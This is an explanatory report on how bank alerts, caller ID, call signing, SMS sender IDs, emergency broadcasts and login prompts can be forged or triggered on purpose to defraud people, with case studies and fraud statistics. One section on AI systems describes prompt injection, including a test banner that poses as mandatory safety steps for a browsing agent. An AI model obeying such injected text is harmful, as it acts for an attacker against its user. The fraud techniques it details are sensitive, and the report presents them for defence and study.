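# Safety mechanisms that open new channels for impersonation and manipulation

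## How a protective message can be forged or set off on purpose

A protective message is a call, alert, warning, refusal or prompt meant to keep its receiver safe by getting them to act or to stop. Banks text customers about suspicious payments, browsers warn about dangerous websites, governments broadcast storm alerts to every phone in a region, and AI systems decline some requests. These messages protect people only if someone acts on them. An attacker who can imitate a message, or trigger a real one at the wrong moment, can exploit that readiness to act and harm the people the message is meant to protect.

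Fraudsters have used fake bank alerts to steal from users of Zelle, a US electronic payment system. *Florida Man Sentenced to 32 Months in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut, 2026) describes the scheme. A customer received a text that appeared to come from their bank, asking whether they had authorised a certain payment. The payment was fictional, so they replied that they had not. A second text said a bank representative would call. The caller told the customer that the money was gone and that they had to work together to reverse the transaction. The customer then made a Zelle payment to an account that looked like their own but which the fraudsters controlled. Between February 2021 and August 2023, the group took $657,680.79 from about 140 people through this and other schemes, an average of roughly $4,700 each.

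A fake alert can work even on a careful customer, who reads it, answers truthfully and moves fast to protect the money, just as a real bank would hope. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), observed in 2025 that fake security alerts aimed at older adults exploit people's vigilance. Young people fall for them too. 10News reported in *Man sentenced in San Diego for impersonating bank employee in fraud scheme* (2026) that three victims aged 22 to 28 lost an estimated $136,300 in a week to a man posing as a bank employee. He had told one victim to withdraw his money so that it could be "safeguarded". According to the FTC (2026), bank impersonators took more money in 2025 than any other kind of business impersonator.

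### Sender, channel, receiver, action

Lorrie Faith Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* treats a security warning as a communication that is sent to a receiver and ideally produces a behaviour. For studying attacks, it helps to split the communication into its sender and the channel that carries it. A protective message can then fail at the sender, the channel, the receiver or the action.

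All four failed in a 2018 fraud on a Bristol couple, which the High Court of Justice's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2021) describes in detail. A man calling himself Jonathan Watts persuaded Dr and Mrs Philipp that staff at their financial institutions were under investigation and that they had to move their savings into "safe accounts". They sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates.

Fraudsters can fake the number a call appears to come from. Dr Philipp tried to check who he was dealing with. Watts had him look up the National Crime Agency's telephone number on its website, and an accomplice then rang from what appeared to be that number to vouch for Watts. A later call showed a real detective's number on Dr Philipp's screen. The FBI's *Cybercriminals Trick Victims into Transferring Funds to "Reverse" Instant Payments* describes the same trick with a bank's support number.

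Authentication means checking that a party is who they claim to be. A bank that asks a caller for a date of birth is checking the customer's identity, but this gives the customer no way to check the bank's. In mutual authentication, each side proves its identity to the other. One-way checks can even help an attacker, because anyone who overhears the answers can repeat them. When Mrs Philipp rang Barclays' fraud department, Watts listened through her husband's mobile phone while she gave her age, her place of birth, letters from her mother's maiden name and the last four digits of her card.

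A digital signature is much harder to forge by eavesdropping. The sender creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true.

The usual way to check a doubtful message is through a separate channel that the attacker does not control. The FTC, for example, advises people to hang up and call a number they know is real. But an attacker may control the second call too. In the Philipp case, the first alert, about a suspicious payment of around £10,000, seems to have come from the real fraud department of HSBC, Dr Philipp's bank. He called back what he thought was that department, and the person who answered passed him to Watts. Watts later said that the genuine caller was one of the suspects.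 When Mrs Philipp missed a call from Barclays, Watts suggested returning it on the landline, which left the mobile free for him to listen in.

Broadcast channels have the same weakness. *From Spoofing to Trust* (Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou, 2026) describes a test network that sent forged emergency alerts to smartphones over 5G, and the phones readily displayed them. The paper proposes that phones compare each warning with the broadcasts of neighbouring cells, the areas that nearby masts serve, and flag an alert that comes from only one source. This automates the idea of checking a message through a separate channel. The defence is presumably weaker if the attacker can imitate several cells, and it would also flag a genuine alert that only one cell carried.

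**Receiver.** A true message sent over an uncompromised channel can still fail because of how the receiver responds. Cranor lists the ordinary reasons: people do not notice the warning, do not understand it, do not know what to do about it, or have seen so many that they have stopped looking. An attacker can add another by reaching the receiver first. Minutes before a detective visited the Philipps to tell them she believed they were victims of fraud, Watts phoned to say that the local police might call and that the Philipps should say nothing about the higher-level investigation. The detective's warning therefore fitted the false story, and they turned her away, then did so again a week later. They accepted that Watts had deceived them only on her third visit.

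*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of 119 papers on fraudulent texts, describes a "security expertise bias", in which people with more security awareness become so suspicious that they get worse at telling genuine messages from fake ones. The review also finds that people who believe they have an account with the organisation named in a message tend to overlook signs of fraud, which makes a bank's own customers easier to deceive in its name.

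Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two payments, and both times she confirmed that she wished to go ahead. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) treats this as settling the question of authority, since she had plainly instructed the bank. The calls correctly established who was giving the instructions, but could not establish whether someone had deceived her. Barclays also had a script for payments over £10,000, which stated that neither bank nor police would ever ask a customer to move money to a "safe account", though the parties disputed what staff had asked her. A further payment of £250,000 failed, regardless of what Mrs Philipp believed, because a police investigator had contacted Barclays about the account and the bank had blocked it.

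Attackers can also relay approvals, which means passing a genuine message between two parties who each think they are dealing directly with the other. In a case that New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes in *Scam victim failed to notice obvious warning signs of a scam* (2024), a false alert led a customer to let a caller into his computer. The caller made payments from the customer's accounts, which triggered one-time codes, short codes valid once that check whether a payment comes from the account holder. The customer read the codes out, so the caller didn't need to guess or break them.

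Two design ideas address this. Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so a code issued for a $50 payment to a named shop can't be used for anything else. A trusted path is a link between a person and trusted software that other software can't imitate or answer, such as a key press that only the operating system receives. Together they let a person see the real action and approve only that action, though a customer who believes in the "safe account" may still approve a transfer to it.

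### Forgery and deliberate triggering

Someone in a borrowed warden's vest who shouts "fire" in a theatre has forged an alarm, while someone who holds a match under the smoke detector has set off a real one. The audience leaves in both cases, but the theatre needs different precautions against each.

Forgery is sending a false protective message while posing as the party entitled to send it. Deliberate triggering is feeding false input to a genuine protective mechanism so that it acts when it should not, to harm someone or to hide something. Cranor separates the two in questions for designers of security indicators, asking whether an attacker can imitate the indicator, so that users rely on the attacker's version, and whether an attacker can deceive the software into displaying an inappropriate one. As an example of spoofing, Cranor cites work by Ye and colleagues, who showed that a malicious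 web server could make a browser display the lock icon of a secure connection when there was none.

Forgery and deliberate triggering need different remedies. Signatures, mutual authentication and trusted paths make forgery harder. They do nothing to stop deliberate triggering and may make it more harmful, since a false alarm that carries the bank's valid signature is more convincing than one without. Deliberate triggering calls for better evidence before the mechanism acts, a penalty for supplying false input, and a quick way to undo the result. However, a detector that demands more evidence will also miss or delay some true alarms.

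Some services lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops people from guessing their way in, but it also lets anyone who knows the username keep the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Security engineers call this a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its users instead of breaking into it. Every component has worked as designed, and the notice telling the owner about the lock is authentic.

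Real attacks often combine forging a message with setting off a genuine one. The New Zealand caller forged an alert, then made payments that prompted the bank to send genuine codes. Signing phone calls would have exposed the forged alert but had no effect on the codes, because they came from the bank.

### The same failures in AI systems

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. Developers often add guardrails, which are checks that block inputs or outputs they class as unsafe. Either the model or a guardrail can refuse a request. A false positive is a harmless item that a safety check classes as harmful. Accidental false positives are mostly a nuisance, but an attacker who can cause them at will can make a system refuse other people's legitimate work.

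Attackers forge messages to these systems mainly through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as browsing the web), includes a banner whose underlying text poses as safety steps the agent must complete before continuing its user's task. The agents being tested read only the page's text description, so the banner's appearance doesn't matter. An agent that obeys makes the same mistake as the Zelle customer, because it accepts a claim of authority that nothing in the channel proves.

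Every check, whether in a bank or around a model, also needs a rule for when it cannot reach an answer because a server is down or the evidence is unclear. A system "fails closed" if it then blocks the item and "fails open" if it lets the item through. Barclays failed closed when it blocked Mrs Philipp's account. During its review, the bank allowed only certain essential payments and warned her that she might wait up to ten days to hear more. The block saved £250,000, but it would have restricted an innocent customer's account for just as long. For ordinary payments, English law is closer to failing open. The Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out its customer's clear instruction unless the two have agreed otherwise. Attackers can exploit either rule by stopping the check from reaching an answer, which denies service to legitimate users if the system fails closed and lets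 the attackers through if it fails open.

### When it pays to ignore every alert

Forgeries do damage beyond the money they take, because they change what a genuine alert is worth. An invented example makes this exact. A customer receives g genuine and f forged alerts a year and cannot tell them apart. Heeding a genuine alert brings a benefit B, and heeding a forged one brings a loss L. Ignoring everything is the baseline, worth zero. Obeying every alert is worth g × B − f × L a year, so it pays only if

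g × B > f × L.

Suppose a customer receives one genuine alert a year (g = 1) and one forgery every four years (f = 0.25). Obeying a genuine alert saves $200 (B), and obeying a forgery loses $5,000 (L). A customer who obeys every alert saves $200 a year but loses an average of $1,250, which leaves them $1,050 a year worse off than if they ignored every alert, even though four alerts in five are genuine. Obeying every alert breaks even only if forgeries fall to one every 25 years (f = 0.04).

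The loss figure is realistic. FOX 11 Los Angeles, in *Officials warn of banking spoof callers draining customers' accounts*, quoted a customer who had sent exactly $5,000 to keep it "safe", and the Connecticut average was close to that. The benefit figure is more open to dispute. If heeding a genuine alert saved $2,000 instead of $200, obeying alerts would pay again. But the attacker has some control over both f and L, and the FTC found that losses in these frauds are often limited only by the money available.

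People can tell real messages from fake ones somewhat. In *A Quantitative Study of SMS Phishing Detection* (2023), 187 participants viewed 16 screenshots of texts and correctly identified 67.1% of the fake messages but only 43.6% of the real ones. If we generously assume that people obey only the messages they accept as real, and that every error on a fake is an acceptance, the customer in the example would heed 43.6% of genuine alerts and 32.9% of forged ones. The expected benefit would fall to about $87 a year and the expected loss to about $411. The break-even point would move from one forgery in 25 years to one in about 19.

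Many people already seem to find it easier to distrust messages than to trust them. Faklaris, Lipford and Tabassum surveyed 1,007 US adults for *Preliminary Results from a U.S. Demographic Analysis of SMiSh Susceptibility* (2023), and *Mitigating Smishing* (2024) reports that 76.5% of their participants wrongly judged simulated real messages to be fake. The figure is suggestive at best, because judging a simulated text in a survey is not the same as ignoring one's bank.

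As a third option, the customer can check each alert through a separate channel before acting. If checking always works and each check takes time and trouble worth c, checking is worth g × B − (g + f) × c a year. With the numbers above, this is better than ignoring every alert as long as a check costs less than $160, and a phone call costs far less. This assumes that the call reaches the bank, but Dr Philipp's call did not.

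## What a caller's number proves, and what it does not

When the National Crime Agency's number appeared on Dr Philipp's phone, it proved almost nothing about who was calling. The number is data sent with the call, and for decades networks displayed whatever the caller's own network or equipment supplied.

Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a decision by the UK communications regulator, explains that a call carries two numbers. Carriers use the Network Number to identify where the call came from. The person being called sees the Presentation Number, which the caller can change. Many callers have good reason to change it. A call centre may show the number of whichever company it is calling for, and an organisation with many offices may want people to ring back on a single line. A rule that forced the two numbers to match would prevent both practices, so carriers need a way to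 tell permitted changes from fraudulent ones.

Text messages have a similar weakness. A business can usually replace its number with a short name, called a sender ID. Phones group texts by matching these names, without checking who sent them, so a message that copies a bank's sender ID appears in the same thread as the bank's real messages. A customer who scrolls up to check finds genuine codes and balance alerts. Fraudsters in Singapore copied the sender IDs of real businesses to gain trust, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA proposes full SMS Sender ID registration and anti-scam filtering solutions*.

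### Following one signed call

US carriers authenticate calls with STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards under which a carrier adds a digital signature to the caller's number. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how the standards work and where they fail.

Suppose a dental clinic calls a patient. The clinic's telephone system asks its carrier to place the call and supplies the clinic's number. The carrier picks one of three attestation levels. It gives an A if it knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use this number. It gives a B if it knows the customer but can't confirm the number. It gives a C if it has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from a foreign network. The clinic got its number from this carrier, so the call gets an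 A.

The carrier now writes a small token containing the calling number, the called number, the time and the letter A. It signs the token with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key. Any carriers in between pass the token along.

The patient's carrier fetches the public key and its certificate, a file in which an approved authority confirms which company holds the key. The carrier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the numbers and time in the token with those of the incoming call. This ties the signature to one call, so a token copied onto a call to somebody else, or replayed an hour later, would fail the check. If everything matches, the carrier can show a tick beside the number or pass the result to the software that decides which calls to block or label as spam.

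All this depends on who can get a certificate. Eleven companies were issuing them in April 2026. To get one, a carrier must first obtain a credential under the policies of an industry body, the Governance Authority, which can also revoke the credential. The FCC knew of no case where the Authority had suspended or removed an issuer, although FCC staff had heard that some issuers supply a disproportionate share of the certificates used for wrongly signed calls.

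The tick shows the patient in Boston only that an identifiable carrier has accepted responsibility for the number, which helps investigators trace the call if it turns out to be fraudulent. The tick suggests more than this, but the carrier has not vouched for the caller's honesty or even confirmed that the caller works at the clinic.

### Losing the signature on the way

The token travels only with internet-based calls. If part of the route uses older telephone equipment, the token is lost and the clinic's call can arrive unsigned. A later carrier may sign the call again, but only with a C, because it has never dealt with the clinic.

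TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use its products. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (TransNexus, 2025) reports that 38.0% of calls arrived with a signature, the lowest share in 18 months. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) reports a share of 54.8%, the highest the company had seen. Signatures are more common on calls between large carriers. The call-analytics company TNS (2025) found verified signatures on 84% of the traffic between seven big US providers in the first half of 2025.

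Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned, so a carrier can't treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud. In practice, carriers let unsigned calls through. Industry groups told the FCC that scammers send calls over older links to remove the signature.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to stop carriers from choosing an older route when one that preserves signatures is available. It also proposed that carriers block unsigned internet calls that show US numbers, except for public safety calls such as those to 911. Calls from older networks would still get through, and the FCC asks whether the rule might lead bad carriers to abandon internet links altogether. The proceeding was still open in September 2026, when 49 attorneys general filed comments urging the FCC to make carriers vet one another more strictly (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen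 'Know Your Upstream Provider'*, 2026).

### Undeserved As

A carrier chooses the attestation level for its own paying customers' calls. In 2024 the FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls (automated calls, usually with a recorded message) that used a spoofed number and a faked voice of President Joe Biden. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The calls carried valid cryptographic signatures on a false attestation.

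The problem goes well beyond Lingo. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. Some of those Bs may have been technically correct, since a B doesn't confirm the caller's right to use the number. An A on a call from an invalid number is harder to excuse, because no customer can have a right to use such a number. According to TNS, in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers gave one to 57% of theirs.

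The FCC calls vague standards the "primary cause" of improper attestations but, a paragraph later, names dishonest carriers as the "main driver". Some evidence favours the second explanation. The call-tracing company ZipDX attributed 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers, out of more than 10,000 voice providers registered with the FCC. But dishonesty is a less natural explanation for the top-tier carriers' 8%. Clearer rules would help careless carriers, but those that profit from scam traffic will probably stop only when other carriers refuse their calls.

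An A still carries some information. The table gives TransNexus's figures for August 2026. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Attestation level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 1,000 calls received |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | about 5 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | about 2 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | about 6 |

A call with a C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But carriers give about four times as many As, so nearly as many robocalls carry an A as a C. This helps reconcile the table with a figure that the caller-identity company Numeracle gave the FCC in 2025, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. A large share of bad calls can have an A even though only a small share of calls with an A are bad.

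The ten signers with the highest robocall rates gave an A, the top level, to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026, down from 89.4% the previous September. These figures come from one vendor's customers and count robocalls, so we can probably infer little from them about live impostors such as Watts, who called the Philipps himself.

### Renting a genuine number

Even when carriers sign calls scrupulously, a criminal has a simple way to get a fraudulent call signed. He can set up a company, rent a Denver number and ring the clinic's patients about an unpaid bill. The carrier knows its customer and assigned the number itself, so it correctly gives the call an A attestation. Ofcom likewise notes that scammers obtain legitimate UK numbers, use them for a while and discard them.

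Layers of resale make such customers harder to see. A carrier may sell service to a reseller that sells it to another reseller, so the carrier that signs the call may know only the first one. A customer may also rent a number from one company and place calls through another that has no record of the number. The FCC calls these "knowledge gaps" and proposes that the company dealing directly with the caller choose the attestation level, even if another company signs the call. This would give the decision to the company that knows the caller, but it would also rely on the honesty of many more small companies.

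Regulators are paying more attention to who can get numbers. In April 2026 the FCC sought comment on requiring carriers to identify new and renewing customers and verify the information they provide. In November it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Internet-calling companies will also need new national-security certifications to get direct access (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). These measures should make numbers more expensive to obtain and abuse, but a front company with convincing documents could still rent one.

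### The name above the number

People recognise names more readily than numbers, but the basic STIR/SHAKEN token contains no name. In the US, the receiving carrier has traditionally looked up the displayed name in a database, and the signature does not confirm that the entry is right. An extension called Rich Call Data can add a name and other details to the signed data.

The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025) proposes that a carrier that tells a customer's phone a number is unlikely to be spoofed must also send a caller name verified by the originating carrier. The FCC still described this as a proposal in May 2026, so a tick may appear on a US phone without a verified name. Ofcom's 2026 decision on foreign calls deals with numbers and doesn't require a verified name either.

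A verified name would help against the Denver impostor, who could no longer appear as the clinic just by renting a number. But if a carrier mistakenly vouched for a caller, the verified name would also make that call more convincing. Several companies told the FCC to fix the attestation problem first.

Some legitimate callers would also lose out. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025) notes that the FCC asked how to protect domestic violence shelters, which may need to hide who is calling. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people through sign-language interpreters, warned that its users' calls may receive a C because of how they reach the network, and that other carriers may then block them or mark them as spam. This could happen to a caller who has done nothing wrong, even if the carrier has followed the standard exactly.

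### Domestic numbers on foreign calls

The US and the UK treat foreign calls with domestic numbers differently. In the US, the first domestic carrier to receive an unsigned foreign call with a US number must sign it before sending it on over an internet link. The carrier normally gives the call a C attestation because it doesn't know the caller. The call can still reach the customer showing the US number. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers mark calls from abroad and that customers see the mark, but it only asked for comment on whether to ban the spoofing of US numbers on foreign calls.

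British carriers rely more on where a call entered the country. Ofcom guidance tells them to block calls from abroad that show UK landline numbers, with limited exceptions. BT said its blocking kept out up to a million calls a day in the first month. Ofcom also keeps a Do Not Originate list of numbers that banks, public bodies and other trusted organisations use only to receive calls. Carriers can block any call that shows one of these numbers. Such a block could have stopped the call that convinced Dr Philipp, if the agency used its public number only to receive calls.

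Mobile numbers have been the gap in checks on calls from abroad, because a British tourist ringing home from Spain makes a genuine foreign call from a UK mobile number. If the tourist's phone is on 4G or 5G, the call passes through the home network, which routinely checks the number. On 2G or 3G, the call may enter the UK through an international gateway company that can't check whether the number belongs to someone travelling abroad.

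Fraudsters appear to be exploiting this gap by faking UK mobile numbers. Ofcom asked UK mobile networks how many calls from abroad with UK mobile numbers they received and how many they knew to be genuine. They received about six times as many as they knew to be genuine, with individual estimates ranging from roughly four to thirteen times. Some of the excess calls are legitimate, because some companies offer virtual UK mobile numbers run from data centres abroad. Ofcom has no data that reliably separates these calls from those with faked numbers, but some carriers reported that scammers had moved to mobile numbers once landline numbers became harder to fake.

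From 15 July 2027, when a call from abroad shows a UK mobile number, the first UK carrier to receive it should withhold the number unless the call arrived by a route that verifies it. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unknown UK mobile number, 17% a withheld number and 8% a number with an unfamiliar foreign country code. If people behave as they say, withholding the number would reduce the calls a scammer gets answered by about 30%, though more would still be answered than if the scammer showed a real foreign number. The greater benefit may be in preventing impersonation, since a scammer can't make a withheld number match a detective's or a relative's.

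Calls home from genuine travellers on older networks will also show no number. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia have avoided this by checking with the customer's home network, as the call comes in, whether the customer is abroad. Ofcom judged this hard to copy in the UK, which has no agreed system for such checks.

### Registers of text senders

To counter copied sender names, organisations can claim their sender IDs in advance on a register, and mobile networks treat unregistered ones as suspect. Singapore launched a pilot in August 2021 and, after scam messages increased, set up its registry in March 2022 (Global Compliance News, 2022). Registration later became compulsory for every organisation that texts under a name. Texts from unregistered senders have carried the label "Likely-SCAM" since 31 January 2023, according to *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) by IMDA, the country's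 media and telecoms regulator.

The regulator credits the registry with a 64% fall in SMS scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, in figures that Commsrisk quotes. SMS scams fell from 10% of all scam reports in 2021 to about 8% in that second quarter. The 64% fall came before compulsory registration and before the label, so it can't measure the effect of either. It may also start from an unusually bad quarter. If the total number of scam reports stayed level, SMS scams made up about 22% of reports at the end of 2021 (8% divided by 0.36), more than double the average for that year, so some of the fall would probably have happened without a registry.

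Singapore planned to go further and block all unregistered sender names after July 2023. However, ScamShield's *Why am I still receiving SMS from "Likely-SCAM" Sender ID?*, a page from the government's anti-scam service, still describes a system of labels. It says labelled texts may be legitimate and advises people to ignore them if the content isn't relevant to them. Because phones group texts by sender, messages from all unregistered organisations appear in one "Likely-SCAM" thread, where texts from a small business that forgot to register are mixed with texts from scammers pretending to be banks.

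The UK is taking similar steps. Rules Ofcom published in July 2026 require mobile companies to prevent fake sender names, block numbers that scammers use and limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, according to MLex's *Mobile phone providers face new UK rules for cracking down on scammers* (2026). The message limits matter because a register of sender names can't stop a scammer from texting from an ordinary mobile number and opening with the bank's name.

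### Emergency alerts that nobody signs

An emergency alert doesn't show a number. Each mast broadcasts the warning to every phone in range, and the phones display it without verifying who sent it. This lets a warning reach a whole area within seconds, including visitors whose phones belong to other networks, but it also means that phones will display a false warning sent from a fake mast.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this on 4G in *This Is Your President Speaking* (2019). They built a false base station from commercially available radio equipment and modified open-source software, and test phones displayed their forged presidential alert, a category that US users could not switch off. They estimated that four portable one-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium with a 90% success rate. The forger has to be within radio range, while a phone scammer can work from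 another continent, but a forged alert sent from nearby could still start a panic in a packed stadium.

The move to 5G has not stopped forged public warnings. In *You Have Been Warned* (2022), Bitsikas and Pöpper forged alerts on 5G and found ways to keep real ones from reaching phones. The phones in a 2026 test by Abou Hasna and colleagues still displayed forged alerts. 5G better protects a phone's own connection to its network, but phones read public warnings from a broadcast channel that lacks this protection.

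Signed alerts are possible, but every phone would need the right public keys, including those of countries its owner is visiting. The manufacturer would also have to decide what the phone does with an alert it can't verify. If the phone displays the alert, forgers can leave out the signature. If it doesn't, a tourist whose phone lacks the local key could miss a real tsunami warning.

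## Fake fraud alerts and bank verification calls

Banks call customers about suspicious payments and text them codes, and criminals who pose as banks rely on customers being used to both. In the Connecticut case, the customers sent the money themselves. In another version, the criminal takes over the account, which usually requires a code that only the bank can send.

### From the alert to the empty account

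Suppose a criminal already has a customer's username and password, perhaps from a fake bank website. The bank doesn't recognise the criminal's computer, so it texts the customer a one-time code that he needs to log in. The criminal has a few minutes to get the code from the customer.

The criminal starts with a false alert. In July 2026, the FCC published an example, a recorded call that supposedly came from the security system of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The recording says someone has asked to change the account's password and tells anyone who didn't make the request to press 1. As with the Zelle texts, people who answer honestly do what the criminal wants.

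Next, the customer speaks to someone claiming to be from the bank's fraud department. The caller may recite the first six digits of the customer's card, which sounds like inside knowledge. CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026) explains that these digits identify the bank and are common to many cards. The UK consumer organisation Which? reports in *Is it really your bank calling?* that the caller may also invite the customer to compare the phone number on the screen with the one on the back of the card. The numbers match because the caller has faked the one on the screen.

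While talking to the customer, the criminal enters their username and password on the bank's real website. The bank texts the customer a code, and the criminal asks them to read it out, supposedly to confirm their identity or cancel a payment. The criminal then tends to reset the password, which locks the customer out, and quickly wire the money away, often to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets, according to the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025). British criminals also use these codes to register a victim's card in a digital wallet, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body.

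A criminal who can't get into an account can still ask the customer to move the money to a "safe account". Some criminals use a second caller to add pressure. The FBI describes fake bank staff who tell a customer that somebody has used their details to buy firearms, then pass the customer to a fake police officer.

### Why a genuine code makes the caller believable

The text with the code really is from the bank. It often appears below the bank's earlier messages and arrives just when the caller said it would, so a customer may reasonably think that a stranger couldn't have made the bank send it.

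An invented example shows how much this mistake can matter. Before the code arrives, a wary customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the caller is genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. The customer assumes that a real employee could always have a code sent, but that only one impostor in 20 could. The code's arrival therefore multiplies the odds by 20, to 5 to 1, and the customer is now 83% sure that the caller is genuine.

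The arithmetic is right, but the "one in 20" figure is wrong. An impostor who has the password can trigger a code whenever he likes, so a code is equally likely to arrive whether or not the caller is genuine. The chance that the caller is genuine should have stayed at 20%.

The code also fits the caller's story if he says that somebody is trying to get into the account, which is true because he is the one trying.

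Banks try to counter these scams with a simple rule about codes. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) tells customers that a genuine organisation will never ask for one. The FBI says only that companies "generally" don't contact people to ask for codes. Any company that does ask weakens the rule for all the others, because its customers learn that an honest caller might ask.

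### What the official figures count

The FTC said in June 2026 that people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. That total covers much more than fake bank calls. Nearly $1 billion of it went to people posing as businesses, including banks, and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies.

According to Quartz (2026), there were about one million reports of imposters. Roughly four out of five involved no loss, and the median loss in the rest was $700. If about 200,000 people lost $3.5 billion, the average loss was around $17,500, or 25 times the median. Most of the money must have come from a minority who lost very large sums.

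The FBI counted more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover between January and late November 2025, with losses of over $262 million. Losses averaged about $51,000 per complaint, but some of the accounts belonged to businesses. The figures also include people who typed their details into a fake website and never spoke to a criminal.

UK Finance has a narrower category for confirmed cases where a criminal posed as the police or a bank and persuaded the customer to make a payment. Victims lost £55.5 million this way in 2025 and got 80% of it back. This total excludes customers who read out a code, because the criminal then makes the payment and banks record it as unauthorised fraud, together with many other kinds of theft. The full UK loss to fake bank calls is therefore higher than £55.5 million, but it is hard to say by how much.

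The table shows UK Finance's figures for police and bank impersonation. The last column divides losses by cases.

| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss per case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 21,177 | £90.9m | about £4,300 |
| 2021 | 29,406 | £137.3m | about £4,700 |
| 2022 | 16,948 | £109.8m | about £6,500 |
| 2023 | 10,594 | £78.9m | about £7,400 |
| 2024 | 7,789 | £67.9m | about £8,700 |
| 2025 | 6,016 | £55.5m | about £9,200 |

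Cases fell by 80% between 2021 and 2025, while the average loss roughly doubled. Similarly, in the Netherlands, the number of victims of fake bank employees fell by 14% to just under 5,900 (DutchNews.nl, 2026), yet their losses rose by more than €3 million to €25.8 million in 2025, according to Betaalvereniging's *Banks are calling out social media platforms for their role in fraud*. The defences may mostly stop hurried, small-scale attempts, or criminals may have learned to pick richer targets.

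UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and payment warnings likely caused the British fall. That may be partly right, but criminals also seem to have moved to other frauds. Losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. New rules requiring banks to reimburse many victims can't explain much of the fall, because they took effect only in October 2024.

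The fall may also be over. Lloyds' customers reported 18% more bank and police impersonation in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though this figure covers only one banking group and one quarter. Across the UK, losses to all frauds in which the customer makes the payment rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

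### Posing as the office that takes complaints

Fraud victims make good targets for a second fraud because they badly want their money back. In April 2025 the FBI (2025) warned that criminals were posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, the office that takes reports of online fraud. The FBI had received more than 100 reports of this since December 2023. Nearly all the victims said the impostor claimed to have recovered their money or offered to help recover it.

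One group created false profiles, joined online groups for fraud victims, and recommended that they contact a "Jaime Quin" on the messaging app Telegram. Quin, who posed as the centre's chief director, claimed to have recovered the victims' money and used that claim to gain access to their financial information.

British criminals also impersonate the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Angeloni's *FCA impersonation scam reports hit almost 5,000 in six months* gives a total of 4,465 reports and says 480 people sent money, about one for every nine reports.

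The FBI tells people that the centre never contacts individuals directly by phone, email, social media or app. In June 2026, the FTC and its partners ran a public campaign called "Never Ever" about things that real agencies and businesses never do. A person who knows such a rule can hang up without investigating the call. But the FBI also says that agents from its local offices may get in touch if they need more information, so an impostor can claim to be from a local office instead.

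### Login prompts that keep coming

Many services have replaced the texted code with an app prompt that asks the customer to approve the login, so the customer has no code to read out. But a criminal who has the password can start one login after another, and each one sends a genuine prompt to the customer's phone. An attacker got into Uber this way in 2022, after a contractor who had not approved the earlier requests accepted one.

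Even a careful person is at risk if there are enough prompts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone approves any one prompt, through a slip or from exhaustion. The chance of at least one approval in n prompts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 3% for three prompts and 40% for fifty. The chance for each prompt won't stay constant, since some people get more suspicious as the prompts pile up and others want the phone to stop buzzing. A service can limit the number of prompts, but if it locks the account at the limit, an attacker can shut the owner out, as they can by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

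Number matching is a better defense. The login screen shows a number that the customer must type into the app to approve the login. If a criminal started the login, the number appears on his screen, where the customer can't see it. The customer can't approve by reflex, and a blind guess at a two-digit number would be right about once in a hundred tries.

Number matching does much less against a criminal who is on the phone. He can read the number to the customer and say that typing it in will block the attacker. In a texted-code scam, the customer reads the code to the criminal instead, but both methods work over the phone. Some prompts also show where the login is coming from. This may alert the customer, though the criminal can say that an unfamiliar city is where the attacker is. CommBank's *Warning as impersonation scams become more sophisticated* (2026) already lists approving transactions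 in the banking app among impostors' requests.

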